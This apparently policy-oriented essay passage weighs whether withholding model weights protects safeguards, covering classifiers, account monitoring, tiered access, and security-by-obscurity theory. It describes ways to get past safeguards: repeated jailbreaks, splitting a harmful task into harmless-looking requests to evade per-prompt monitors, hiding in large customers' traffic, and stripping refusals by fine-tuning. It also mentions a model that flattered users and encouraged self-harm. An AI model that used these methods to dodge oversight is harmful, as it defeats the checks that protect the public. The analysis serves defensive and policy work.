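# Whether withholding model weights protects AI safeguards

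## What is withheld, and what an attacker can do without it

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very long list of numbers, its weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the program and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are most of what that money buys. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's help, and can also change its behaviour by changing the weights.

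A closed-weight model stays on the machines of its developer, or of a company that hosts it for the developer, and everybody else sends it text over the internet and gets text back. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 among the examples current in October 2026. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, because the weights are enough.

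AI companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep weights private. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes closed models as the business that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still depend on. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the argument independently of the companies that make it.

### Where the safeguards sit

Here, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the model itself. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. The resulting tendency to decline is stored in the weights, so a copy of the weights includes it.

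Other safeguards are programs that run separately from the model on the developer's servers. An external classifier is a second model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Monitoring systems log user activity and flag unusual patterns, so staff or software can warn users or close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a model's operator can watch its internal computations while it runs, which ordinary users cannot do.

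Published test results often cover only one of these places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. OpenAI ran those tests without the classifiers it uses in production, and describes the results as measuring one layer. The figures should therefore understate the protection on the live service. They are closer to the protection an attacker would face with a private copy of the weights, before altering them.

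Some safeguards depend on both the weights and the systems around them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's training lets the company widen the range of things the model refuses for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These extra refusals come from the weights but depend on a flag from OpenAI's systems, and nobody would set that flag on a private copy.

### Three kinds of access

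Security researchers classify attackers by what they can access. In *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on language models, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box attacker has the weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats customers of a fine-tuning service as a separate case. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. These customers upload the examples, but the provider does the training, and the customers see only the fine-tuned model's outputs.

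| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | How often the attacker can try | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text that goes in and the text that comes back | The wording of the request | Until a rate limit or a ban stops the account | Every request and answer, the account behind them, the model's internal computations |
| Black-box with a fine-tuning service | The same, plus how the retrained model behaves | The wording, and the model's behaviour by way of the uploaded examples | As many training jobs as the provider accepts, and then as in black-box access | The same, plus the uploaded examples and the retrained model |
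| White-box | The weights, and everything the model computes on the way to an answer | The weights, the surrounding code, any filter that came with them | Without limit, apart from the cost of hardware | Nothing directly; at most indirect traces, such as altered copies that users post in public |

The column on repetition matters because an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. Suppose, for simplicity, that each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then the chance that the safeguards hold through *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, they hold through ten attempts about 90 percent of the time, but through a hundred only about 37 percent. The same safeguard therefore gives much more protection if the service closes the account after ten attempts than if it lets the attacker continue, provided the attacker can't open another account.

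Real attempts are not independent, because attackers read the refusals and adjust. In one of its evaluations of Astra, OpenAI accounted for this by letting automated attackers adapt over several turns. It counted the model as successful over *n* attempts only if it avoided unsafe help in all *n*. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who submits a single prompt, gets a single reply and cannot follow up. Both are black-box tests as the table defines them, but a good score against the weaker attacker is only weak evidence of how the model would do against one who keeps trying.

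Fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights with their own examples without ever holding the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that several of the studies in which further training brought out harmful behaviour used such services. Offering fine-tuning on a closed-weight model therefore gives up part of the protection of closed weights, but not all of it, because the retrained model still runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can keep screening requests and answers. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still describes such a service for Google's closed models.

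The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that once a model has been downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe its use. Developers can look for indirect signs by studying altered copies on public sites, or by watching for abuse of their own comparable closed services and inferring that something similar is happening elsewhere. The framework states that these techniques do not close this gap in visibility.

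### Three effects of withholding weights

Withholding model weights has at least three effects, which can occur separately, though people who argue about closed weights tend to speak of it as having only one.

Withholding the weights hides information about the model. Without them, an attacker can't compute gradients or look at what happens inside the model when it refuses a request, and has to work by trial and error from the outside. Zingg and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that white-box attacks, which use this information, can outperform the best black-box attacks, which do not. The practical advantage depends on how well black-box attacks already work, and Zingg and colleagues also say that in many cases these succeed at a high rate.

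Withholding the weights also keeps the model running on the developer's machines. Even if a developer published everything else, including the model's architecture, its training data and a complete account of every classifier, an attacker who had studied it all would still have to send the harmful request through the developer's servers, where the classifiers would check it. The classifiers might fail, but the attacker could not switch them off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can do: update the filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down. It concludes that open release removes all of these options. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI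 went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

Finally, developers who keep weights closed usually also keep secret how their safeguards work, such as what a classifier looks for, how suspicious a request must be to trigger action, and what standing instructions the model receives. A developer could publish the design of its classifiers and still withhold the weights, but in practice developers seem to withhold several things together. When Zingg and colleagues sorted models by what their makers publish, they found no notable example of a model with closed weights and an open training process or open data. They are more tentative about whether knowing the guardrails helps attackers than they are about the weights, and cite only "some evidence".

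Hiding the model's internals and hiding the safeguards' design are both forms of security by obscurity, which relies on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Critics of obscurity appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. Keeping the model on the developer's machines protects it by controlling access, so an objection to obscurity does not automatically apply. Much of the dispute over closed weights confuses these two kinds of protection. Defenders use the benefits of access control to justify secrecy about classifiers, while critics treat the failures of secrecy as evidence that access control is worthless.

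Keeping a model's details secret and keeping control of it are not fully separate, because anyone who stole the weights would get both the model's internals and the power to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Knowledge can also leak without the developer losing control. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "grey-box" attacker who lacks the full weights but knows a model's architecture or training methods, or has seen its logs. Such an attacker knows much of what was secret but still has to go through the developer's service.

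### One request, two deployments

Suppose first that someone asks an app built on one of OpenAI's closed models for help producing a dangerous pathogen, and wraps the request in a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a documentation page for businesses that build such apps, describes much of what happens next.

The request arrives under the business's account. If the business has followed OpenAI's recommendation, the request also carries a code that stands for the individual user. A classifier sorts the request by risk. The model may refuse on its own, and Astra refuses more readily if OpenAI has already flagged the user. If the model begins to answer, OpenAI may hold the answer back from a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees no text. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks all further requests that carry the user's code.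 A business whose traffic repeatedly scores as high risk gets an error and a warning by email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

This system has gaps. The user codes are optional, and a blocked user can return under a new account unless the business prevents it, which OpenAI asks businesses to do. A jailbreak that gets past both the model and the classifiers will produce an answer, perhaps without anyone noticing. The page also illustrates secrecy about design, since it describes the penalties in some detail but gives no figures for the risk thresholds that trigger them.

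Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer or a rented one. The developer has no account to close and no code to block, and no one can hold an answer for review. If the developer supplied a classifier with the weights, the user can leave it off; Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools trivial. The only remaining safeguard is the model's refusal training. If the model refuses, the user can reword the request and try again as many times as necessary, with no one monitoring the attempts. The user can also remove the refusals by further training, or download a copy from which somebody else has already removed them. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise but has lately become far easier and more popular. If the developer later learns of the jailbreak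 and corrects the model, the user can keep running the uncorrected copy.

Someone who downloads the weights faces different obstacles. Running a large model takes powerful hardware. The developer may have kept dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less for an attacker to extract. The model may also be weaker than closed ones, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models.

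### The three views

People who agree on all of these facts still disagree about how much protection closed weights give.

One view is that closed weights are a real barrier, because safeguards outside the model work only where the developer runs it. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* argues that open weights are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. A second view is that secrecy gives false security, because attackers can break closed models without the weights, while outsiders lose the chance to find and fix flaws. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) attributes much of the success of open-source software to outsiders having that chance. A third view is that withholding weights only delays attackers, because open-weight models soon reach the abilities that closed models have today, and an attacker who can't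 get past a closed service can wait for them.

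## The view that closed weights are a real barrier

People who regard closed weights as a real barrier mostly point to access control. A developer that runs the model itself decides who may use it, for what and how often, and can change those decisions later. People with this view can concede that outsiders know a lot about closed models, and even that some jailbreaks work, because anyone with a working jailbreak still has to use it on the developer's machines.

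### Structured access

OpenAI offered GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, only through an online service, partly so that it could respond if people misused the model. In *Structured access* (2022), the researcher Toby Shevlane turned this practice into a general proposal. Discussion among AI researchers had until then centred on which papers, code and models developers should release. Shevlane argued that developers could let people use a system through "controlled, arm's length interactions" without handing over the system itself. This would keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach while letting people continue to use the safe ones.

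For this to work, the developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from doing this. They can only write restrictions into a licence, which is hard to enforce. In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence expressly forbids.

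A developer that offers its model as a service can use software to help enforce its terms. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company also runs classifiers that flag requests for help developing frontier AI models, and others that flag attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic reasons that a written rule is least effective against the developers most willing to break it.

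*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on policy, points out that "Jailbreaking doesn't remove safeguards; it just circumvents them." A successful jailbreak still produces a harmful answer, but the classifier will check the same user's next request and keeps running for everyone else. Jailbreaks circulate, as altered copies of open-weight models do, but the developer can see every attempt to use one on a closed model.

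### What the developer can enforce

Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it launched Fable 5. It wrote in the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Separate classifiers are therefore used to detect risky topics, and when one triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5, which has the same weights but not these restrictions, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Fable 5, with its classifiers running, scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

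So for people who ask openly, the classifiers cancelled most of what the new model added in that field. Disguised requests are a harder test. Anthropic, judging its own product, concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" after both it and outside testers had tried.

Withholding the weights also stops users from retraining the model, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. This prevents accidents as well as attacks. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

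A service also counts requests and charges for them, though the charge deters hardly anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. If an attack took 10,000 requests, each with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the bill would be $240. Metering is still useful because rate limits slow the attack down and billing ties each request to an account, which the developer can close. The developer can also ask who is behind an account before opening it. Casper and colleagues include these "know your customer" checks, familiar from banking, among the measures that a service makes possible.

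The developer can also change which requests are allowed after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. The company kept the block on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. The change applied to the running service, so no user could keep the old settings.

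This change loosened the safeguards. The company could also tighten them, which a developer that had published the weights could not do, although a company with paying customers might be less willing to tighten safeguards than to loosen them.

### One model, two levels of access

A developer that controls access can also give some users more of it than others. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

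Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and high-risk security tasks, such as generating exploits and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and a later model, Opus 5, answers the blocked biology requests.

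Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who have not joined the security programme have a middle level of access. They can have Mythos scan code for vulnerabilities through a product called Claude Security, but they have no general access to the model. This is close to what Shevlane had in mind. Access can also vary by subject. When Mythos 5 came out in June, the trade news site CMOtech UK reported that Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

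Publishing the weights would undo all of this. Fable differs from Mythos in the software around the model, so if Anthropic published Fable's weights, anyone who ran them without the classifiers would have something very close to Mythos. By Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A developer that publishes weights gives the people who attack hospitals and power grids everything it gives the people who defend them. For powerful models, I think this is the view's best argument, because it holds even if the safeguards are imperfect, as long as they make Fable less useful to an attacker than Mythos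 would be.

Tiers also let a developer widen access step by step. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic first considered this class of model so disruptive that only a handful of organisations could have it, and released a public version less than three months later. The same approach can end in open release. Casper and colleagues propose staged deployment for open-weight models, in which the developer first grants partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Özcan and colleagues likewise reject a choice between "open" and "closed", and want developers to publish weights only when credible evidence shows that the risks are under control. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but do not accept this as evidence of safety, because developers could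 not recall the weights once such misuse appeared.

Tiering mostly burdens people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately kept a wide margin that it expected to block some benign uses. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be right, but the number of blocks measures inconvenience to users, and it could have fallen because the classifiers became more accurate or because they became more permissive.

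Withholding weights also lets developers decide which uses to block. Shevlane's essay discussed the objection that structured access puts power in developers' hands. Anthropic's classifiers against frontier AI development illustrate this problem. Anthropic says it uses them because of the danger of speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards, and that it is uncertain how severe this danger is. But Anthropic also competes with those developers, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counts. Anthropic can also set the rule without anyone else's agreement.

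### What the developer sees and the attacker doesn't

An attacker who works through a service sees only the replies to their own requests, while the developer can see every user's requests and so can recognise patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that "[s]ome attacks only become visible across multiple requests" and gives the example of a jailbreaking method that sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation might look like clumsy wording on its own. Each step of an espionage campaign or data extortion can likewise pass for ordinary office work. This is why Anthropic began in June 2026 to require that prompts and answers for Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no retention.

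The developer's advantage grows with the number of attackers, because it learns from each failed attempt about a method that other people may be about to try. The attacker learns that one wording failed, and may not learn why if the developer says little about its classifiers.

An invented example shows how this makes an attack harder. Suppose that an attack needs 10,000 probes, or trial requests, that the developer's systems flag 2 percent of them, and that the developer bans an account after five flags. An account then lasts about 5 ÷ 0.02 = 250 probes, so the attacker needs about 10,000 ÷ 250 = 40 accounts, while an attacker with a local copy of the weights needs none.

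More generally, if an attack takes *N* probes, and the developer flags a share *p* of them and bans an account after *k* flags, the attacker needs about *Np* ÷ *k* accounts. When *N* ÷ *k* is 2,000, the attacker needs 200 accounts if the developer flags 10 percent of the probes, but only four if it flags 0.2 percent. The strength of the barrier therefore depends on how suspicious the probes look, and a skilled attacker will try to make them look less so.

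The strength of this barrier also depends on how hard it is to open an account. An attacker might open 40 free accounts in an afternoon, but requiring a verified identity for each would be a serious obstacle. It also helps if the developer can recognise a returning attacker. If the developer spots and closes half of the attacker's new accounts before they can be used, the attacker has to open about 80 to get 40 that work. If the developer catches nine out of ten, the attacker has to open about 400. Checking identities and detecting links between accounts can therefore matter as much as the classifier.

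Banning every account after five flags would not work for all customers, though. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 10,000, a business that sends a million requests a month would still collect about 100 false flags a month and lose its account within two days. The developer has to be more lenient with large customers or track the individual users behind each one, and that leaves room for an attacker to hide in a large customer's traffic. Some attackers already try to do this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports misuse involving stolen credentials of business customers, and says that such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

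### Where monitoring falls short

The attacker also has the advantage of knowing which of their requests belong to the attack. The developer has to work this out, which is hardest when every request looks innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, leaving one person dead and seven injured. He asked ChatGPT not how to build a bomb but questions such as how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

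To study this kind of misuse, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-guarded models usually refused. They then compared ordinary jailbreaks with attacks that split a task into several harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about half the questions correctly under the split attack, compared with about 1 percent when asked directly. Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions, so the gain in real knowledge is smaller than it looks. More important for monitoring, detectors that check one prompt at a time were much worse at identifying the split requests than the jailbreaks.

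As a remedy, Brown and colleagues propose tracking each user over time and judging the accumulated requests together, which they found promising. Only someone who runs the service can do this, so the study supports the barrier view in one respect, because the attacker had to use the strong model through the service and leave a record there. But the tracking fails when the attacker changes accounts, as they acknowledge, and also when the attacker changes companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can each compare requests across their own customers, but unless they share what they find, each sees only part of an attack that uses both.

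Logs also can't stop an attack unless a person or program notices the pattern and acts in time. OpenAI's usual seven-day grace period for high-risk business accounts is reasonable for an honest company whose customers misbehave. But an attacker who controlled such an account could send the example's 10,000 probes in a week, at one request a minute, unless a classifier or a block on the individual user stopped them sooner.

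Records that let the developer find attackers also raise privacy concerns, because they contain everyone else's work. Banks and hospitals often have strong reasons not to leave such records with a supplier. Anthropic tried to address this concern by restricting staff access. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation, and only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Their tools prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each time they look. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it belongs to a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

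This was not enough for many customers. On September 1, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement that it had developed with more than 100 customers. Under the new arrangement, the records sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. By late November, business customers could keep their prompts and the model's responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Anthropic says that the arrangement still detects misuse. How well it can compare traffic across customers will depend on what information leaves those servers. Anthropic had promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Classifiers could still check each of their requests as it arrived, but Anthropic would have had no stored prompts from those customers to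 search for patterns.

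## The view that secrecy gives false security

Critics of closed models can accept that a developer is able to block requests and close accounts, but they object to the secrecy that comes with this control. A developer that hides how its model and safeguards work may overestimate their strength, and the outsiders who could correct that mistake can't examine them properly. Computer security researchers made this argument about ciphers and software long before anyone made it about AI.

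### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, a study of how armies should design their ciphers. One of its six requirements, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key, a short secret that the correspondents share, has to stay hidden. A whole army uses one design for years, so the enemy will probably capture a copy, and replacing the design means re-equipping everybody, while replacing a key takes minutes. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used."

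It isn't obvious which part of a closed-weight system corresponds to a cipher's key. The credential that lets a user into the service is a better match than the weights, because the developer can revoke it at once and issue another. An army can replace a lost key with another picked at random, but a developer can't stop a stolen copy of the weights from working. Keeping the weights secret also gives less protection than keeping the key to a good cipher secret. Nobody can read the cipher's messages without the key, but a jailbreak can draw harmful answers from a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

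By Kerckhoffs's standard, a service should still block harmful requests from an attacker who has read a full description of its classifiers. Its safeguards should also hold if the weights are stolen. A closed-weight model fails this second test because the thief can run it without the classifiers. An open-weight model fails too, because everyone already has the weights and anyone can train the refusals away. Publishing a model that falls short doesn't make it meet the standard, which requires a system designed well enough that publishing it would do no harm.

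### What hiding costs the defender

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They concede that if a company builds the best defences it can and then keeps quiet about them, attackers may well have a harder time, because they first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because a flaw exists whether or not the company talks about it, and a malicious person may find it anyway.

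Secrecy also gives the company less reason to look for flaws. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an example. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special cryptographic processors whose design was fairly obscure. For most of two decades few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them, so the lack of published attacks was not evidence that they were secure. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective.

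Anderson also describes security vendors who kept quiet about bugs and shipped fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage. After he and two colleagues found weaknesses in cash-machine systems, Citibank won an injunction in February 2003 to stop them from reporting what came out at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

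Hall and colleagues argue mainly that secrecy keeps away outsiders who could find flaws. Programmers call this idea Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The security company RSA once offered prizes to anyone who could break its systems, and many companies now pay such "bug bounties". The US standards agency NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions with several rounds, publishing every candidate in full and inviting the whole field to attack them. Companies then use the winning methods inside products whose overall design they keep secret. AI developers could likewise open their safeguards to public scrutiny while keeping the systems around them private.

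Their longest example concerns anonymised data. Companies and governments used to publish records with the names removed, believing that this protected the people in them. Some specialists voiced doubts, but practice changed only after researchers identified individuals in data that firms such as AOL and Netflix had released. The work also led to differential privacy, a mathematical way to measure how much a published statistic can reveal about one person. The example is a success for open research, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to publish weights, because the overconfident organisations were the ones that published and, as Hall and colleagues remark, they could not take the data back.

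Hall and colleagues see in AI the same hostility that security researchers faced decades ago. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Such rules may keep honest researchers from looking for flaws but won't stop criminals.

Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. They also don't ask for the disclosure of every detail, and they identify one difficulty that they think has no good parallel in security. AI developers train and filter their systems against numerical measures, such as a classifier's score for how harmful a request is, and a measure becomes easier to game once people know what it is. Hall and colleagues still expect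 important benefits from publishing such measures, since outsiders can't understand a system without them, but they leave open how to weigh these benefits against the risk of gaming.

Much of this rests on experience and anecdote. Three formal analyses address when openness helps, and their conclusions differ because they use different assumptions.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under standard assumptions, a system is equally secure whether it is open or closed. Openness helps attackers find flaws faster, but it helps defenders just as much.

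The proof uses reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as testers find and remove bugs. Give each bug *i* a rate *E*ᵢ at which random tests trigger it. The probability that the bug is still undetected after *t* tests is then e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*), so the common bugs disappear early and the rare ones linger. The danger from any single bug falls exponentially, but as the common bugs go, rarer ones take their place as the main source of failures. Across a large number of bugs the total therefore falls much more slowly, and over a wide range the probability that the next test causes a failure is about

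*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate. Engineers know this as a rule of thumb: to get software that runs for 100,000 hours between failures, somebody has to test it for at least that long.

If the source code is hidden, each bug becomes λ times harder to find. Anderson cites one estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If the defenders tested with the code and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' success rate drops to *K*/(λ*t*), so secrecy has helped. But if the defenders' testers also lacked the code, their effective testing was only *t*/λ. Substituting this for *t* in *K*/(λ*t*) cancels the λs and returns the rate to *K*/*t*.

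Suppose finding flaws takes five times as long without the code (λ = 5), and *K* is set so that 10,000 hours of testing on open code yields software that fails once in 10,000 hours. Testers who spend 10,000 hours without the code achieve only as much as 2,000 hours of open testing would. An attacker who had the code would then need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw. An attacker without it would need about 10,000, the same as for the open system.

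The cancellation depends on who does the testing. A software company's own staff usually test with the code before outsiders test without it, giving a closed product a head start. Anderson expected this head start to disappear quickly, because a few dozen employees do far less testing than tens of thousands of outside users, even if λ is as high as 100. The developer of a closed-weight model has a similar head start, since its staff can inspect the weights and attackers can't. How long it lasts depends on how much of the later testing outsiders do, and that share could be very large for a service with many millions of users.

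Anderson lists the ideal conditions: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, they are independent and similarly distributed, testers find them at random, and the developer fixes each one as soon as it is found. He didn't believe these conditions held in practice. He compared his theorem to the one in economics that under ideal conditions every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. When European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules coincided with huge differences in revenue. Such a theorem is useful because it helps people work out which departures from the ideal to look for.

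Some departures from the formula favour openness. Programmers may take more care over code that strangers will read, and users of open software may report problems more effectively. At the time, Windows and the open-source system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. Under the formula, the extra use should have made Windows far more reliable. Anderson inferred that some mix of better code and better testing had made up for Linux's smaller number of users.

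Attackers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on whether the system is open. If a system has a million bugs, and each causes a failure once in a billion hours, then together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours. An attacker therefore needs about 1,000 hours to find one bug. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand of the million bugs, so the chance of having found the attacker's bug is about 0.1 percent.

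A language model may be closer to this case than to ordinary software, because people can phrase a harmful request in practically endless ways. The comparison isn't exact, since many jailbreaks resemble one another, so one change to a model or classifier might stop a whole family of them, and a single jailbreak may work on many topics. Still, if jailbreaks are effectively unlimited, inviting more people to find them does little good unless each discovery leads to a defence against similar ones.

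### Swire's conditions

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, but soldiers in the Second World War heard that loose lips sink ships. These slogans can't both be right everywhere. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire reconciles them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
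|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh the two effects | Military and intelligence: keep it secret |

How much attackers gain depends largely on how often they can try. A hidden trap works well against the first soldier who walks into it, but badly once the rest of the army has seen it spring. Swire argues that computer systems are usually like a trap that everyone has seen, because attackers can easily probe a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption method again and again, learning from each attempt. His earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), treats communication among attackers as a separate factor, since a secret that one of them uncovers may soon reach the rest.

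A hosted AI model doesn't fit fully on either side. Anyone with an account can probe it, as they can probe a firewall, but the developer can limit the attempts and close the account. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes an exchange in which a critic on a security mailing list objected that attackers can run any program as often as they like. Swire replied that they sometimes can't, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access. This reply describes a closed-weight model well, and it suggests that secrecy about safeguards lasts longer when the developer is good at detecting people who probe them.

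Swire concludes that defenders gain most from disclosure when many separate parties run the system, no one can warn only the friendly ones, and no one has the authority to make them all install a repair. Ordinary software meets all three conditions, while an army meets none because it knows who its own people are and can give them orders. A closed-weight developer resembles the army in this respect. It runs the model itself, so a privately reported flaw can lead to a repair for everyone without a public announcement. But a private report can't attract researchers who don't yet know there is anything to study.

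Evidence from software shows the trade-off. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that discoverers disclosed to everyone at once with attacks on flaws they first disclosed only to a limited group, such as the software's maker. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. In a summary for LSE, based on 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same either way. With full disclosure, attacks started and ended sooner.

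A likely reason the attacks ended early is that publicity led people to install fixes sooner. If so, the finding applies to AI only where a fix exists and reaches the systems under attack. Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model could make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier, because a fix would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats a company's commercial reasons for secrecy separately from its security reasons. Competition can lead a company to hide trade secrets from its rivals, or to publish an open standard because that brings in more business.

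### Who searches, and where

In Anderson's model, testers and attackers find bugs at random. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of “Security by Obscurity”*, instead let people choose where to search. Their paper is an attempt to prove what the security field had mostly taken from experience. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper with Hall and Mundahl.

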